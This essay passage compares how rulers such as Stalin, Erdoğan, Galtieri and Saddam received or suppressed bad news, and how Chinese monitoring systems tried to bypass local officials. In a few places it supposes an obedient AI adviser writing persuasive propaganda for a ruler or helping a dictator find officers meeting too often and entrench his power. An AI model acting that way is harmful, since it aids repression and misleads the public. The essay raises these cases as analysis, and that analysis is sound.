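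Stalin was willing to take some precautions. He approved many preparations in the western military districts, and on 21 June he let the army send out a warning that the Germans might attack on the 22nd or 23rd. If an adviser had persuaded him to send it a week earlier, it would not have stopped the invasion, but commanders would have had time to disperse their aircraft, and the warning could have saved many planes and soldiers. Gorodetsky doubts that Stalin had any safe alternative that would have much improved the country's position, but Anderson thinks he had more room for manoeuvre, especially in dealing with Britain.

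### Erdoğan's theory

Erdoğan has led Turkey since 2003, first as prime minister and then as president. The country holds contested elections, but V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems, classifies it as an electoral autocracy because those elections are not free and fair enough for a democracy. Since 2018 the president has been able to appoint and dismiss the central bank's governor by decree.

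Most economists think higher interest rates reduce inflation. Borrowing becomes more expensive, so people spend less, and savers have more reason to hold the currency. Erdoğan has long said the opposite, that high interest rates cause inflation. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee (2023), in *Exchange rate and inflation under weak monetary policy*, used the policy that followed from this belief as a natural experiment. They described the central bank's behaviour with a standard rule, shown here without its term for economic growth:

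interest rate = *r* + target + *φ* × (inflation − target)

Here *r* is the normal interest rate after subtracting inflation, and *φ* is how strongly the bank reacts when inflation misses the target. To control inflation, *φ* should be greater than 1, a condition known as the Taylor principle. If *φ* is below 1, the interest rate rises by less than inflation, so borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms when it should become more expensive. The table shows this using Turkey's actual target of 5% and invented values for *r* (2%) and inflation (20%).

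| Reaction to inflation (*φ*) | Interest rate | Interest rate minus inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29.5% | +9.5 points |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | −5.5 points |
| −0.2 | 4% | −16 points |

In the Turkish data, *φ* was consistent with the Taylor principle until about 2010, then fell below 1 and was soon indistinguishable from zero. In the autumn of 2021 it was effectively negative, because the bank cut rates as inflation rose. By September 2021 a dollar cost about 420% more in lira than in early 2003, compared with an average rise of about 30% in the currencies of ten comparable countries.

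There is some truth in Erdoğan's theory. High interest rates and high inflation tend to occur together, because lenders want compensation for rising prices, and in the long run low rates go with low inflation. Neo-Fisherian economists argue that a central bank can reduce inflation by permanently lowering its rate. Gürkaynak and colleagues explain that this works only if people take the lower rate as a sign that the bank is aiming for lower inflation and will achieve it. If they conclude that the bank has stopped caring about inflation, they expect prices to rise faster, which makes prices rise faster.

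In 2018 one of Erdoğan's economic advisers wrote in a newspaper column that this research was what the president had been arguing all along, and that lesser economists could not understand its subtleties. An obedient AI adviser, if Erdoğan had asked it for such a column, would have written a more persuasive defense of his view.

### Four governors and a falling lira

The central bank resisted quietly for years. It kept its official rate low to avoid angering the government but made commercial banks borrow through more expensive channels, including a lending window it did not normally use for this purpose. Gürkaynak and colleagues take this as evidence that the bank knew its policy was too loose.

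Erdoğan then began replacing central bank governors. He dismissed Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019 for refusing to cut the policy rate, which stood at 24%. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut it to 8.25%, but the lira fell, and Erdoğan replaced him in November 2020 with Naci Ağbal, who raised it to 19%. Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal in March 2021 and appointed Şahap Kavcıoğlu, a former member of parliament for the ruling party who had written columns supporting Erdoğan's theory.

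Even Kavcıoğlu did not cut rates at first. In August 2021 Erdoğan announced that inflation could not rise any further because interest rates were coming down. That month the bank left its rate at 19% and promised to keep it above inflation. It broke the promise in September, and by December it had cut the rate to 14%. On 20 December a dollar cost more than twice as much in lira as it had just before the first cut. The government then promised that if the lira fell, the Treasury would compensate people who kept their savings in it. The bank also sold a large amount of foreign currency, and the lira partly recovered.

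| | Policy rate | Official annual inflation | Lira per dollar (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 19% | 19% | 8 |
| December 2021 | 14% | 36% | 13 |
| October 2022 | 10.5% | 86% | 19 |
| May 2023 | 8.5% | 40% | 20 |
| March 2024 | 50% | 69% | 32 |
| Early December 2026 | 36% | 30% | 51 |

Annual inflation compares prices with those of a year earlier, so the jump in prices that followed the lira's collapse eventually dropped out of the comparison. The fall in inflation between October 2022 and May 2023 therefore does not show that Erdoğan was right about interest rates.

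Erdoğan won re-election on 28 May 2023 and changed course within weeks. He appointed Mehmet Şimşek, a former finance minister whom foreign investors trusted, to run the economy, and by March 2024 the central bank had raised its rate to 50%. Erdoğan said his opinion of interest rates had not changed but he had accepted the steps Şimşek wanted to take.

More than three years later, the damage remains. The bank has started cutting rates again, most recently from 37% to 36% on 22 October 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye's Central Bank cuts policy rate by 100bps to 36 percent* (2026) reports. Inflation was below 30% in September for the first time since November 2021, but it was back at 30.08% by November, according to Xinhua's *Türkiye's annual inflation ticks up to 30.08 pct in Nov* (2026). The bank expects 21% at the end of 2027 and 13.5% a year later. It blames energy and freight costs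 for the slow progress, though its governor, Fatih Karahan, said in late November that inflation expectations had also improved less than the bank had hoped.

The official figure may also be too low. Euronews' *Kasımda yıllık enflasyon* (2026) reports that ENAG, a group of independent Turkish researchers, put November's inflation at 44.57%. The policy rate is about 6 points above the official inflation figure but more than 8 points below ENAG's. An AI adviser could help by building its own price index from shop and payment data. Such an index would have made little difference in 2021, because the official figures already showed the policy failing.

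### Whether low rates were a mistake

Perhaps Erdoğan kept interest rates low to win re-election. Low rates encourage borrowing and growth, and inflation reduces the real value of existing debts, so voters may have benefited before they noticed the harm. Turkey's economy grew by about 11% in 2021 and 5% in 2022. Erdoğan kept rates low until the 2023 election, won it with 52% of the vote, and then allowed them to rise. On this reading, the policy achieved its aim, and there was no failure of judgment for an adviser to correct.

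Gürkaynak and colleagues think Erdoğan wanted low rates partly because he needed fast growth, with Turkey holding so many elections and referendums, and partly because he mistakenly believed that high rates caused inflation. They also mention the global financial crisis, when steep rate cuts helped the economy without causing high inflation. Those cuts worked because demand was weak, but the government apparently expected the same result in normal times. The researchers rule out public debt as a motive, at least early on, because it fell from about 40% of GDP in 2010 to 28% in 2017.

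The electoral explanation fits 2022 and 2023 better than 2021. The cuts began about twenty months before the election, and the collapse of the lira that winter was bad publicity. Erdoğan wanted cheaper borrowing, but interest rates on consumer loans and five-year government bonds rose as the policy rate fell, because lenders expected more inflation. Borrowers could still gain, since inflation rose even faster than the rates they paid. But a government with fairly low debt could have won votes by raising wages and pensions, with less harm to the currency, so low rates were probably a poor choice even for winning elections.

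Erdoğan has also cited Islamic teaching against interest. If he considered low rates a religious duty, he was willing to accept inflation to keep them low. He may not have separated his motives himself, because people easily believe a theory that recommends what they already want to do. The timing suggests that he began the cuts mainly because he believed in them, and that the approaching election gave him a reason not to admit they had failed.

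### Distrust, theory and other aims

Stalin changed his mind about the invasion once it was under way. Erdoğan saw official inflation rise from 19% to 36% in four months and then to 80% by August 2022, yet the central bank cut rates again that month. He blamed the lira's fall on foreign enemies and speculators. If a ruler distrusts his sources, an adviser can look for evidence the ruler can check himself, but more evidence is much less useful to a ruler who accepts the figures and has his own explanation for them.

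The two problems can overlap. Stalin decided which reports to distrust partly on the basis of his theory that Hitler would avoid a war on two fronts. Even if an adviser had proved that a spy was honest, Stalin could have concluded that the Germans had deceived the spy.

An adviser could ask a ruler who is attached to a theory to predict the results of his policy and to say in advance what would make him reverse it. Erdoğan came close to making such a commitment in August 2021, when he said that inflation could not rise further. Inflation did rise, and he continued with his policy. Laboratory studies that link power with ignoring advice suggest he is not unusual, so this method probably works only with a ruler who already wants to find out whether he is wrong.

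An AI adviser might have had more success arguing from within Erdoğan's own theory. Even by neo-Fisherian reasoning, lower rates reduce inflation only if people trust the central bank to bring it down, and dismissing governors destroys that trust. The adviser could have told him that, if he wanted low rates to work, he should first leave the bank alone. Taking this advice would have meant giving up his control over the bank, though not admitting that he was wrong about interest rates.

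If Erdoğan's main aim was to win the election, the adviser would have helped him do it. The promise to compensate savers halted the lira's collapse almost overnight and let him keep rates low for another year and a half. An adviser that could invent more schemes like it might have kept the policy going even longer. It could also have explained to him, years earlier, how the central bank was quietly charging banks more than its official rate, and he could have stopped it.

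## Two lost wars: Argentina replaced its leader and Iraq did not

Unlike Stalin and Erdoğan, Leopoldo Galtieri, the general who ruled Argentina, lost power after his mistake. In April 1982 his government seized the Falkland Islands, or Malvinas, which Britain had held since 1833. Britain retook them within eleven weeks, and Galtieri was out of office three days after the surrender. Saddam Hussein, the president of Iraq, invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost a much larger war six months later, yet he ruled for another twelve years. Both men misjudged how their opponents would respond, but only Galtieri had colleagues who could remove him.

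### Why Argentina's rulers expected no war

The commanders of the army, navy and air force governed Argentina as a junta. On 12 January 1982 they ordered plans for taking the Falkland Islands in case talks with Britain failed. The fullest account of what followed is the Comisión de Análisis y Evaluación's *Informe Rattenbach* (2007), a reprint of the secret report that six retired officers under General Benjamín Rattenbach finished in 1983. The officers' files are also the main surviving record of Argentine decisions just before and during the war, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Rattenbach Enquiry files*.

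The officers found that the junta had relied on two unwritten assumptions. It expected Britain to respond with diplomacy, or at most to send some forces for the sake of its image. It also expected the United States to stop any fighting and make both sides negotiate. Argentina planned to land, withdraw the landing force after about five days, and bargain from a stronger position.

These assumptions were less foolish than they look now. In 1976 Argentina had put a scientific group on the South Sandwich Islands, which Britain also claimed, and Britain had not used force to remove it. Britain was also planning to cut its surface fleet from 66 ships to 44. Egorov and Sonin, in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, mention the argument that the junta had reasons to expect a muted response, but still call its defeat highly predictable. That seems a little strong. It was predictable that Britain might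 fight, but it had to do so 8,000 miles from home.

The junta's secrecy made this hard to find out. It gave the work to three officers, one from each service, and allowed them no assistants. They could not consult other departments or see documents they needed. Even so, they warned in their written conclusions that Britain might respond with force. By the commission's account, they then failed to stress the danger at the decisive meeting on 26 March. The junta therefore had a warning, though a weak one, and ignored it.

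The planners had said the forces would be ready from 15 May. On 19 March a party of Argentine scrap-metal workers landed on South Georgia, another British-held island, and Britain sent a ship with 22 marines to remove them. The junta brought the invasion forward by about 45 days, and Argentine troops landed on the Falklands on 2 April. Argentina had no plan to defend the islands against a serious attack until 12 April, a week after the first British warships sailed.

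*2 de Abril de 1982* reports that one school of historians thinks the junta acted mainly for domestic political reasons. Argentina was in an economic crisis and the unions were protesting. The invasion was hugely popular, which made it harder to undo. Galtieri's public promises to the crowds left him little room to bargain, so a plan to occupy the islands and negotiate became a plan to hold them. The commission thought the junta had every reason to back down when it learned that the United States would support Britain, but the junta sent more troops.

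Officers also kept bad news from their superiors. On 9 June a general told Galtieri that the soldiers were in good physical condition and excellent spirits, though some of the troops were already showing signs of malnutrition. The islands' capital fell five days later, which surprised Argentina's highest authorities.

### Galtieri's fall

The war killed about 650 Argentines and 255 British servicemen. On 17 June the army's generals forced Galtieri out. They could do this because his power came from his post as army commander, which they could give to someone else. The junta had replaced the previous president, Roberto Viola, with Galtieri six months earlier, which shows that a group able to remove its leader can still choose a worse one.

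In December 1982 a new junta ordered Rattenbach's inquiry, in which officers bluntly criticised their own commanders. They found that the old junta had gone to war unprepared, after hasty and faulty planning, and at a time that suited the enemy. For example, it had acted just before the British naval cuts and while equipment for its French missiles was still on the docks in Marseille. It had then missed real chances of an honourable settlement.

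Argentina's last dictator ordered the report kept secret for fifty years, but President Cristina Fernández released it after about thirty, according to MercoPress' *Argentina declassifies scathing review of blunders committed during Malvinas war* (2012). Britain had published its own inquiry within seven months of the war. By the end of 1983 the military had handed power to an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, and in 1986 a military court sentenced Galtieri to twelve years in prison.

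Argentina therefore replaced its leader quickly, but only after a defeat that nobody could deny. The other two commanders shared his assumptions, so they did not stop him beforehand.

### What Saddam's officers told him

After the American-led invasion of 2003, a team under the researcher Kevin Woods studied thousands of captured Iraqi documents and interviewed dozens of Saddam's former ministers and generals. The American military commissioned the resulting history, the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006).

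Saddam decided to invade Kuwait after consulting only his son-in-law. Ten years earlier he had decided to attack Iran while at a holiday resort, without consulting anybody. Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, who had no part in the Kuwait decision, told Saddam in September 1990 that war with the United States was inevitable and that Iraq would lose. Saddam angrily ended the meeting and later dismissed him. That autumn Saddam told his advisers that he had forbidden the intelligence services to analyse America from press reports, because that was his own speciality.

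The coalition gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. An Iraqi brigadier recalled that no senior officer dared to suggest withdrawing, because that might imply the invasion had been a mistake. The coalition's ground forces then defeated the Iraqi army in about four days.

Saddam called the Gulf War a victory. According to DVIDS's *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime*, Woods told reporters that Saddam had corrected his commanders' assessments of the war and was proud of having stood up to 33 nations. After that, officers who reviewed the war had to start from the position that invading Kuwait had been a sound decision. At one recorded review, the commander of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, boasted that his bunkers had been well hidden and his losses few. Argentina's generals, by contrast, had commissioned an honest report on their war, although they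 then hid it.

In December 1995 General Raad Hamdani told a military conference that Iraq could not match American technology and should prepare for guerrilla war. Saddam replied that if this were right, the officers in the room would all be dead. The next speakers had planned to say something similar and quickly changed their reports. The air force had been about to say that it would be finished by the end of 1996 for lack of parts and training, but instead told Saddam that it would be stronger by then.

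Most officers lied because they were afraid. In 1982, when the war with Iran was going badly, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice, and the health minister suggested that he step down until peace came. According to a relative of the minister, Saddam had the minister taken away and sent his body to his wife in pieces. The other ministers then all agreed that Saddam should stay.

But people also lied to protect earlier lies. Around 2000 Saddam told his son Qusay to get about seventy broken-down military vehicles repaired. The mechanics took the money, and an inspector found the vehicles clean and freshly painted. At a second inspection none would start. Qusay ordered his staff not to tell Saddam, because he had already told him that the vehicles worked.

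Many of these stories come from defeated officers who had good reason to blame Saddam, and Hamdani is the source for his own brave speech. But the captured recordings and documents make the general picture hard to doubt. Woods's team doubted that accurate reports would have prevented disaster. In 1994, when Saddam announced a second invasion of Kuwait, several division commanders gently warned him that they could not yet fight the Americans. He told them war was a spiritual battle, and gave up the plan only after tens of thousands of American soldiers had arrived in Kuwait.

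### An army too divided to rebel

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, Shia Muslims in the south and Kurds in the north rose against Saddam. The Republican Guard, which had achieved little against the coalition, crushed the revolts. According to a senior officer, Saddam then made protecting the regime the armed forces' first priority, dealing with neighbouring states their second, and defending against another American-led attack their third.

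The regime protected itself by making sure that no group of officers could organize a coup. It kept the regular army farthest from Baghdad and the Republican Guard closer, and let only the smaller Special Republican Guard enter the city. The army was not even allowed maps of the city. Commanders of neighbouring units could not coordinate their plans, and one had to send scouts to find the Iraqi troops next to him. Hamdani, who by then led a corps, invited every spy in his headquarters to his staff meetings, including those he was not supposed to know about, so that none would report a secret meeting.

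Saddam chose a cousin to command the Special Republican Guard. The defence minister said afterwards that the man also suited the post because he was not clever enough to threaten Saddam and not brave enough to join anyone else's plot. The cousin called it the most dangerous job in the regime and spent most of the 2003 war in hiding. Militias that Saddam had created to put down revolts took weapons from the regular army, then dissolved or suffered heavy losses when the Americans invaded.

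The commander of one armoured division, by contrast, trained his troops as he liked and spoke freely to other commanders during the war. When interviewers asked why, he said that he came from Tikrit, Saddam's home region, and the others did not. The army's weakness was therefore largely something Saddam chose to accept, although twelve years of sanctions and bombing had also worn it down. Even a well-run army would almost certainly have lost in 2003, but it could have made the invasion harder.

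Given Saddam's own aims, this was not obviously a mistake, since he survived several attempted coups in the 1990s, including at least one by members of the Republican Guard. His error was believing, almost until the end, that the Americans would never go all the way to Baghdad. An AI adviser could have told him that seventy vehicles did not work, but it would have had more trouble telling him which generals he could safely allow to talk to each other.

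### Who starts wars and who pays for losing them

The political scientist Jessica Weeks has tested whether cases like these follow a pattern. She sorts autocracies by whether insiders can hold the leader to account and whether civilians or soldiers are in charge.

| | Civilians in charge | Soldiers in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders can punish or remove the leader | Machine (China after Mao) | Junta (Argentina in 1982) |
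| No one can reliably do so | Boss (Iraq under Saddam) | Strongman (Uganda under Idi Amin) |

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Weeks found that juntas, bosses and strongmen were more likely than democracies to start military conflicts, but machines were not. She argues that party officials tend to be sceptical of military force, while officers see it as useful and normal. Bosses and strongmen often rose through violence and have nobody to restrain them.

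Weeks's *Dictators at War and Peace* finds that personalist rulers were more likely to lose the wars they started, but could survive all but the most serious defeats. Leaders of party machines and military juntas usually lost office after a defeat. Argentina and Iraq both fit this pattern. Saddam stayed in power after losing Kuwait and fell only when a foreign army took Baghdad.

The findings about defeat rest on a small number of cases, because few autocracies have started and lost a full-scale war. Regimes are also difficult to classify. An interview in UW–Madison's *Jessica Weeks* gives Mao as an example of an unchecked ruler, but Blattman and colleagues showed that researchers' measures of personalism give different results for him. Weeks's results also do not mean that every check on a ruler prevents wars, since Argentine officers acting as a committee chose to invade as well as to remove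 Galtieri.

### When insiders can afford to remove a leader

Besley and Kudamatsu's point that insiders remove a bad leader only if their own power does not depend too heavily on him helps to explain why Saddam's colleagues left him in place. In a simplified version of their argument, insiders enjoy privileges worth *B* under the present leader. If they remove him, they have a chance *k* of staying in power, and in that case they gain an extra *G* from better government. If they lose power, they get nothing. They should act if

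*k* > *B* / (*B* + *G*)

With privileges worth 10 and a gain of 2, they need to be more than 83% sure of keeping power. If a disaster raises the gain to 10, a 50% chance is enough.

Argentina's generals could replace Galtieri and, for the moment, keep running the country. Iraq's defeat should also have made removing Saddam more attractive, but the revolts that came with it probably made it less so, because members of the ruling Ba'ath Party had reason to think the rebels would kill them too if he fell. Saddam had encouraged this kind of dependence from the start. In 1979 he had 66 senior party members executed as traitors, and by one account their replacements supplied the firing squads.

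Besley and Kudamatsu found that leaders changed more often in successful autocracies than in unsuccessful ones. They also found that when a leader of a successful autocracy died of natural causes, the ruling group tended to keep power and choose a successor. Both findings fit their theory, though success may also make it easier to change leaders, since doing so is less risky for a rich and stable regime. Jones and Olken's study of deaths in office showed that replacing a leader does not by itself fix bad government.

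### The American mistake of 2003

Elected governments also misjudge wars. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 because its leaders believed that Saddam had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. They also underestimated what the war would cost. The White House budget director had suggested 50 to 60 billion dollars, but by 2011 Congress had approved about 800 billion. Nearly 4,500 American service members and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died.

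The American decision to invade Iraq resembled Saddam's decision-making in some details. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the American army's chief of staff, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The deputy defence secretary publicly dismissed the estimate, and the administration went ahead with the invasion. Unlike Khazraji, Shinseki kept his post until his term ended, and newspapers reported his warning.

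| | Argentina | Iraq | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | April 1982 | August 1990 | March 2003 |
| Leader left office | June 1982 | April 2003 | January 2009 |
| Time between them | 11 weeks | 12 years 8 months | 5 years 10 months |
| How he left | His fellow generals forced him out | A foreign army overthrew him | He reached the limit of two terms |

Argentina's junta replaced its leader much faster than the United States did. In October 2004 the chief American weapons inspector reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, and a month later voters re-elected President George W. Bush. This was partly because Argentina suffered one clear defeat, while the Americans won the invasion in three weeks and then gradually lost control of the country. American voters also suffered only a small part of the harm. Iraqis suffered most of it and could not vote in American elections,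 so elections correct mistakes mainly when those mistakes hurt voters.

Elections did change who ran the war. In November 2006 Bush's party lost both houses of Congress, and he replaced his defence secretary the next day, though he then sent more troops. In 2008 voters chose Barack Obama, who had opposed the war from the start. American troops left in December 2011 under an agreement Bush had signed. They returned in 2014 to fight the Islamic State, so the withdrawal may have been partly a mistake too.

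This kind of correction is slow and allows a lot of harm before it happens. But unlike in Iraq, critics could make their case without being killed, everybody knew when they could next change the government, and the losers went home safely. A leader who can expect a quiet retirement has less reason to do whatever it takes to stay in power. Egorov and Sonin point out that the war did not threaten political stability in the United States the way Galtieri's and Saddam's wars did in their countries.

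### Why advice cannot replace removal

Argentina's junta kept specialists out of the planning because it feared leaks. An AI adviser could have supplied much of their knowledge without more people learning of the plan. It would probably have challenged both assumptions and pointed out that nobody had planned to defend the islands. But if Galtieri had asked only how to take them, its best advice might have been to wait until Britain had scrapped more ships, and Argentina could then have won a later war.

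Saddam already had Khazraji's warning, so an adviser would have had to offer him something more useful, such as a way out. In August 1990, two weeks after invading Kuwait, he had shown he could back down when he made peace with Iran by giving up the gains of an eight-year war. Nobody in Iraq could publicly object, whereas Galtieri would have had to explain a retreat to the crowds. A ruler without critics can sometimes reverse himself more easily than one who has to justify himself to the public, and an adviser who had presented withdrawal from Kuwait as another clever bargain might just have persuaded Saddam.

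If the ruler will not reverse himself, someone has to remove him, and an obedient adviser cannot do that. It can recommend that he resign, as the Iraqi health minister did, and it would survive giving the advice. But the ruler could refuse and then ask it how to stay in power. It could tell him which officers were meeting too often, or how to make his colleagues share the blame for his crimes. In the formula, such advice would lower *k*, the insiders' chance of surviving his fall.

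A mistake ends when the ruler drops it or when others remove him and his successor drops it. If these happen at steady yearly rates *a* and *r*, the mistake lasts on average

1 / (*a* + *r*) years

The adviser raises *a* by showing the ruler his error, and lowers *r* by helping him survive it. The table uses invented rates.

| | Ruler reverses himself (*a*) | Others remove him (*r*) | Average life of the mistake |
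|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded ruler, no adviser | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.0 years |
| Open-minded ruler with adviser | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.5 years |
| Stubborn ruler, no adviser | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.0 years |
| Stubborn ruler with adviser | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6.7 years |

The adviser doubles the rate at which both rulers reverse their mistakes, but it makes the stubborn ruler's mistakes last longer. The rates are not fully independent. A ruler who feels safe may find it easier to admit a mistake, and one who fears his generals may fight on to avoid looking weak, so helping a ruler stay in power could sometimes shorten an error. This seems unlikely for Saddam, because he grew more confident in his own judgment the longer he survived.

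The generals too could in principle have used AI advisers to work out whether they had enough support to act, but Saddam would have controlled who could use them. In the 1990s only a few Iraqi officials had internet access, and most of those refused to use it because the secret police were watching.

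## Chinese systems built to get round local officials

When Saddam's son Qusay sent an inspector to check seventy broken-down vehicles, the mechanics fooled the inspector with fresh paint. China's central government has tried to avoid such deception by relying less on people's reports. Since 2004 it has built an online disease-reporting system, a network of automatic air-pollution monitors and software to detect corrupt officials. One purpose of all three was to stop local officials from hiding bad news, as they had hidden failed harvests during the famine. The systems collect facts rather than give advice, but an AI adviser would depend on the same kinds of facts, so they are the closest thing to a real test of whether machines can remove an information failure.

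### Air pollution before and after automation

Chinese city leaders depend on their superiors for promotion, and since 2005 those superiors have judged them partly on the environment. For years the cities' own environmental bureaus measured the air, and the central government accepted their figures without checking. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number. Public doubts about the official figures grew after 2008, when the American embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings that were typically higher.

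Between 2012 and 2014 the central government automated air monitoring in 367 cities. Stations sent their readings to Beijing in real time, and anyone could look them up on a website or a phone. If a station's readings differed from those of others nearby, the system raised an alert.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the change to measure how much the cities had been under-reporting. They found the exact date of automation for 654 stations in 123 cities. The air itself should not change suddenly on the day a city changes its reporting system, so a sudden jump in the figures must come from the reporting. Their model, slightly simplified, is

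reported pollution = *b* × automated + trend before or after the switch + weather + month effect + station effect + error

"Automated" equals 0 before the switch and 1 after it, so *b* is the size of the jump. The study looked at PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, because the equipment and method for measuring it stayed the same. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation. A permanent difference that large would shorten the average person's life by about 2.2 years.

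The season does not seem to explain the jump, even though many cities made the switch on 1 January, when winter pollution is at its worst. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump after the researchers adjusted for season and weather, and neither did the monitors at five American consulates. Reported PM10 also stayed higher for at least a year. The bureaus seem to have under-reported mainly where it helped them. PM10 determined a city's official pollution score more than 90% of the time, and reported nitrogen dioxide, which rarely affected the score, rose by only 6%.

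Of the 74 cities with good enough data to examine separately, 33 had clearly under-reported pollution, and under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted places. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, repeated the analysis with different weather data and got the same overall result. They found a jump in the satellite haze in one part of the sample, but it was too small to matter.

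Greenstone and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate what the stations should have reported before they were automated. It learned how PM10 was related to weather and to haze measured by satellite after automation, and applied that relationship to the earlier years. The corrected average was 29% higher than the reported one. An AI adviser could do the same for a ruler, but only if it had some reliable readings to learn from. Many of these cities had none until the government automated the stations.

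The public benefited too. Online searches for face masks tripled just after automation, though the government was also publicizing the dangers of pollution at the time, so better data may not explain the whole increase. An adviser reporting privately to the ruler would not have informed the public.

### Why the disease reporting system missed Wuhan

Local leaders were reluctant to report SARS, a new coronavirus, as it spread in China in 2002 and 2003. In April 2004 the government launched an online system for reporting infectious diseases, which cost 730 million yuan. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* reports that 98% of health facilities at county level and above were using it by 2014. A doctor who diagnosed one of 39 listed diseases could enter the case online, and officials in Beijing could see it within hours. According to *Application of Big Data Technology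 for COVID-19 Prevention and Control in China*, the report gave the patient's name and address, the dates of illness and diagnosis, the disease and how it spread. From 2008, software searched these entries for early signs of an outbreak.

The system often worked. In November 2019 it helped China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warn the public about plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. Four months earlier, more than 8,200 officials had taken part in an online drill for an outbreak brought in by a traveller. Gao Fu, the CDC's director, said that viruses like SARS could appear at any time but that there would never be another SARS incident.

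Steven Lee Myers investigated what happened in Wuhan a few weeks later for the New York Times, in an article the NZ Herald republished in 2020. Doctors there began seeing patients with a strange pneumonia in December, many of them connected with a seafood market. By 30 December local disease-control offices had counted 25 cases, but none was in the national system. Gao found out that day because someone had leaked two city government documents online. Hospitals entered the first cases in the system on 3 January.

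The rules allowed doctors to report "pneumonia of unknown etiology", or unknown cause. But for serious diseases of unknown cause they also required a phone call or fax to an agency chosen by the health authorities, according to *Status and Challenges of Public Health Emergency Management in China*. Over the years hospitals had also got used to asking local health officials before reporting anything embarrassing. On 3 January a district official told a doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital to report cases only after superiors had given notice.

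The city's health commission then counted only patients who had visited the market or been in close contact with another patient who had. This rule excluded much of the evidence that the virus was spreading between people elsewhere in the city. For most of the first half of January, Wuhan reported no new infections.

An air monitor takes readings whether or not anyone wants them, but the disease system relied on doctors to report cases, and their hospitals answered to the local officials the system was supposed to bypass. A faster computer in Beijing would not have helped, because the cases were not in the database.

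Missing reports explain only part of the delay. Dali Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, notes that by the turn of the year officials had seen several genetic sequences of the virus, from laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing. They and their experts focused on the market and underestimated the risk of spread between people, which was a failure of judgment. The first CDC team reached Wuhan on 31 December, but the government did not close the city until 23 January. One study cited in the New York Times report estimated that acting three weeks earlier might have prevented 95% of China's cases. Three weeks earlier, on 2 January, Beijing already knew there was an outbreak but not how serious it was, partly because Wuhan was still keeping cases out of the count.

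An AI adviser that could read hospital records directly would have been more like an air monitor. It might have noticed that several hospitals had pneumonia patients from one market who did not respond to the usual drugs. But 25 cases are not many in a city of 11 million people in winter. An adviser that checked 300 cities every week and raised a false alarm in 1% of its checks would produce 156 false alarms a year, or about 1,560 in a decade, and outbreaks like SARS may be a decade or more apart. At a rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 16 false alarms a year, which investigators could probably handle. A genetic sequence resembling SARS would have been a much stronger warning than a few extra cases of pneumonia.

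Even then, someone would have had to investigate in person. When a Beijing epidemiologist visited Wuhan on 9 January, local officials told him that the illness was quite mild and that hundreds of close contacts had stayed healthy. Hospital records are also less reliable than they seem, because local officials could tell doctors to write "influenza" if they knew that a machine in Beijing was reading the records.

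In February 2020 Xi Jinping, China's leader, called the epidemic a major test of the country's system of government and ordered improvements. Dali Yang argues that the changes concentrated on laws, equipment and command structures and largely avoided the political reasons for the delay. The two most important legal changes, a revised infectious-disease law and a new law on public health emergencies, did not come until 2025. The political scientist Jane Duckett and her co-authors found that the reforms after SARS centralized disease reporting but also left the everyday relationship between local governments and Beijing unchanged; in ordinary times a hospital director still had more to fear from the mayor than from the CDC.

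### The software called Zero Trust

Another Chinese system, which the researchers who worked on it called Zero Trust, monitored the officials themselves. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's discipline inspectors developed it. It could compare more than 150 government databases, and it looked for signs of possible corruption, such as a sudden rise in an official's savings or a relative bidding for a government contract. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had built the road it had received money for.

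The popular story that Zero Trust caught 8,721 officials and that governments turned it off because it was too good seems to come from a single newspaper article, Stephen Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (South China Morning Post, early 2019). The article relies mostly on unnamed researchers and officials, so its details are hard to check.

Even if the figures are right, they are less impressive than they sound. Zero Trust had caught the 8,721 officials since 2012, and most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Over about the same period the party disciplined an estimated 1.4 million people nationwide, so Zero Trust's share was about 0.6%. But it covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's area. Without knowing how many officials worked there, we can't tell whether it found more corruption than ordinary investigators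 did.

How governments treated the system is more informative. Its developers tried it in poor, remote places to avoid provoking powerful officials. No officials in one county wanted to hand over their data, though a party inspector there said they usually did with a bit of pressure. By the time the article appeared, at least three local governments in Hunan province had stopped using the system. An inspector elsewhere in Hunan who still used it said his office was under enormous pressure.

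Some of the objections were reasonable. Zero Trust did not give good explanations for why it flagged someone, and no law authorized it to search the databases. One researcher said only that the governments that dropped it might not feel comfortable with new technology, and none of those governments answered Chen's questions. But a local government that can turn off the system investigating it will probably find a reason to do so. City governments could not simply turn off the air monitors, because Beijing required the monitors.

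China is still pursuing the idea. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that in early 2026 eight central agencies told officials to use AI to look for rigged bids for public contracts. State television had just shown the case of Feng Jiang, a manager of state-owned assets in Zhejiang province. Investigators detained him in January 2025 after an AI flagged suspicious bids, and a court later sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for taking bribes. Kam's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025) says that AI tools such as DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, have made the party's anti-corruption campaign more efficient.

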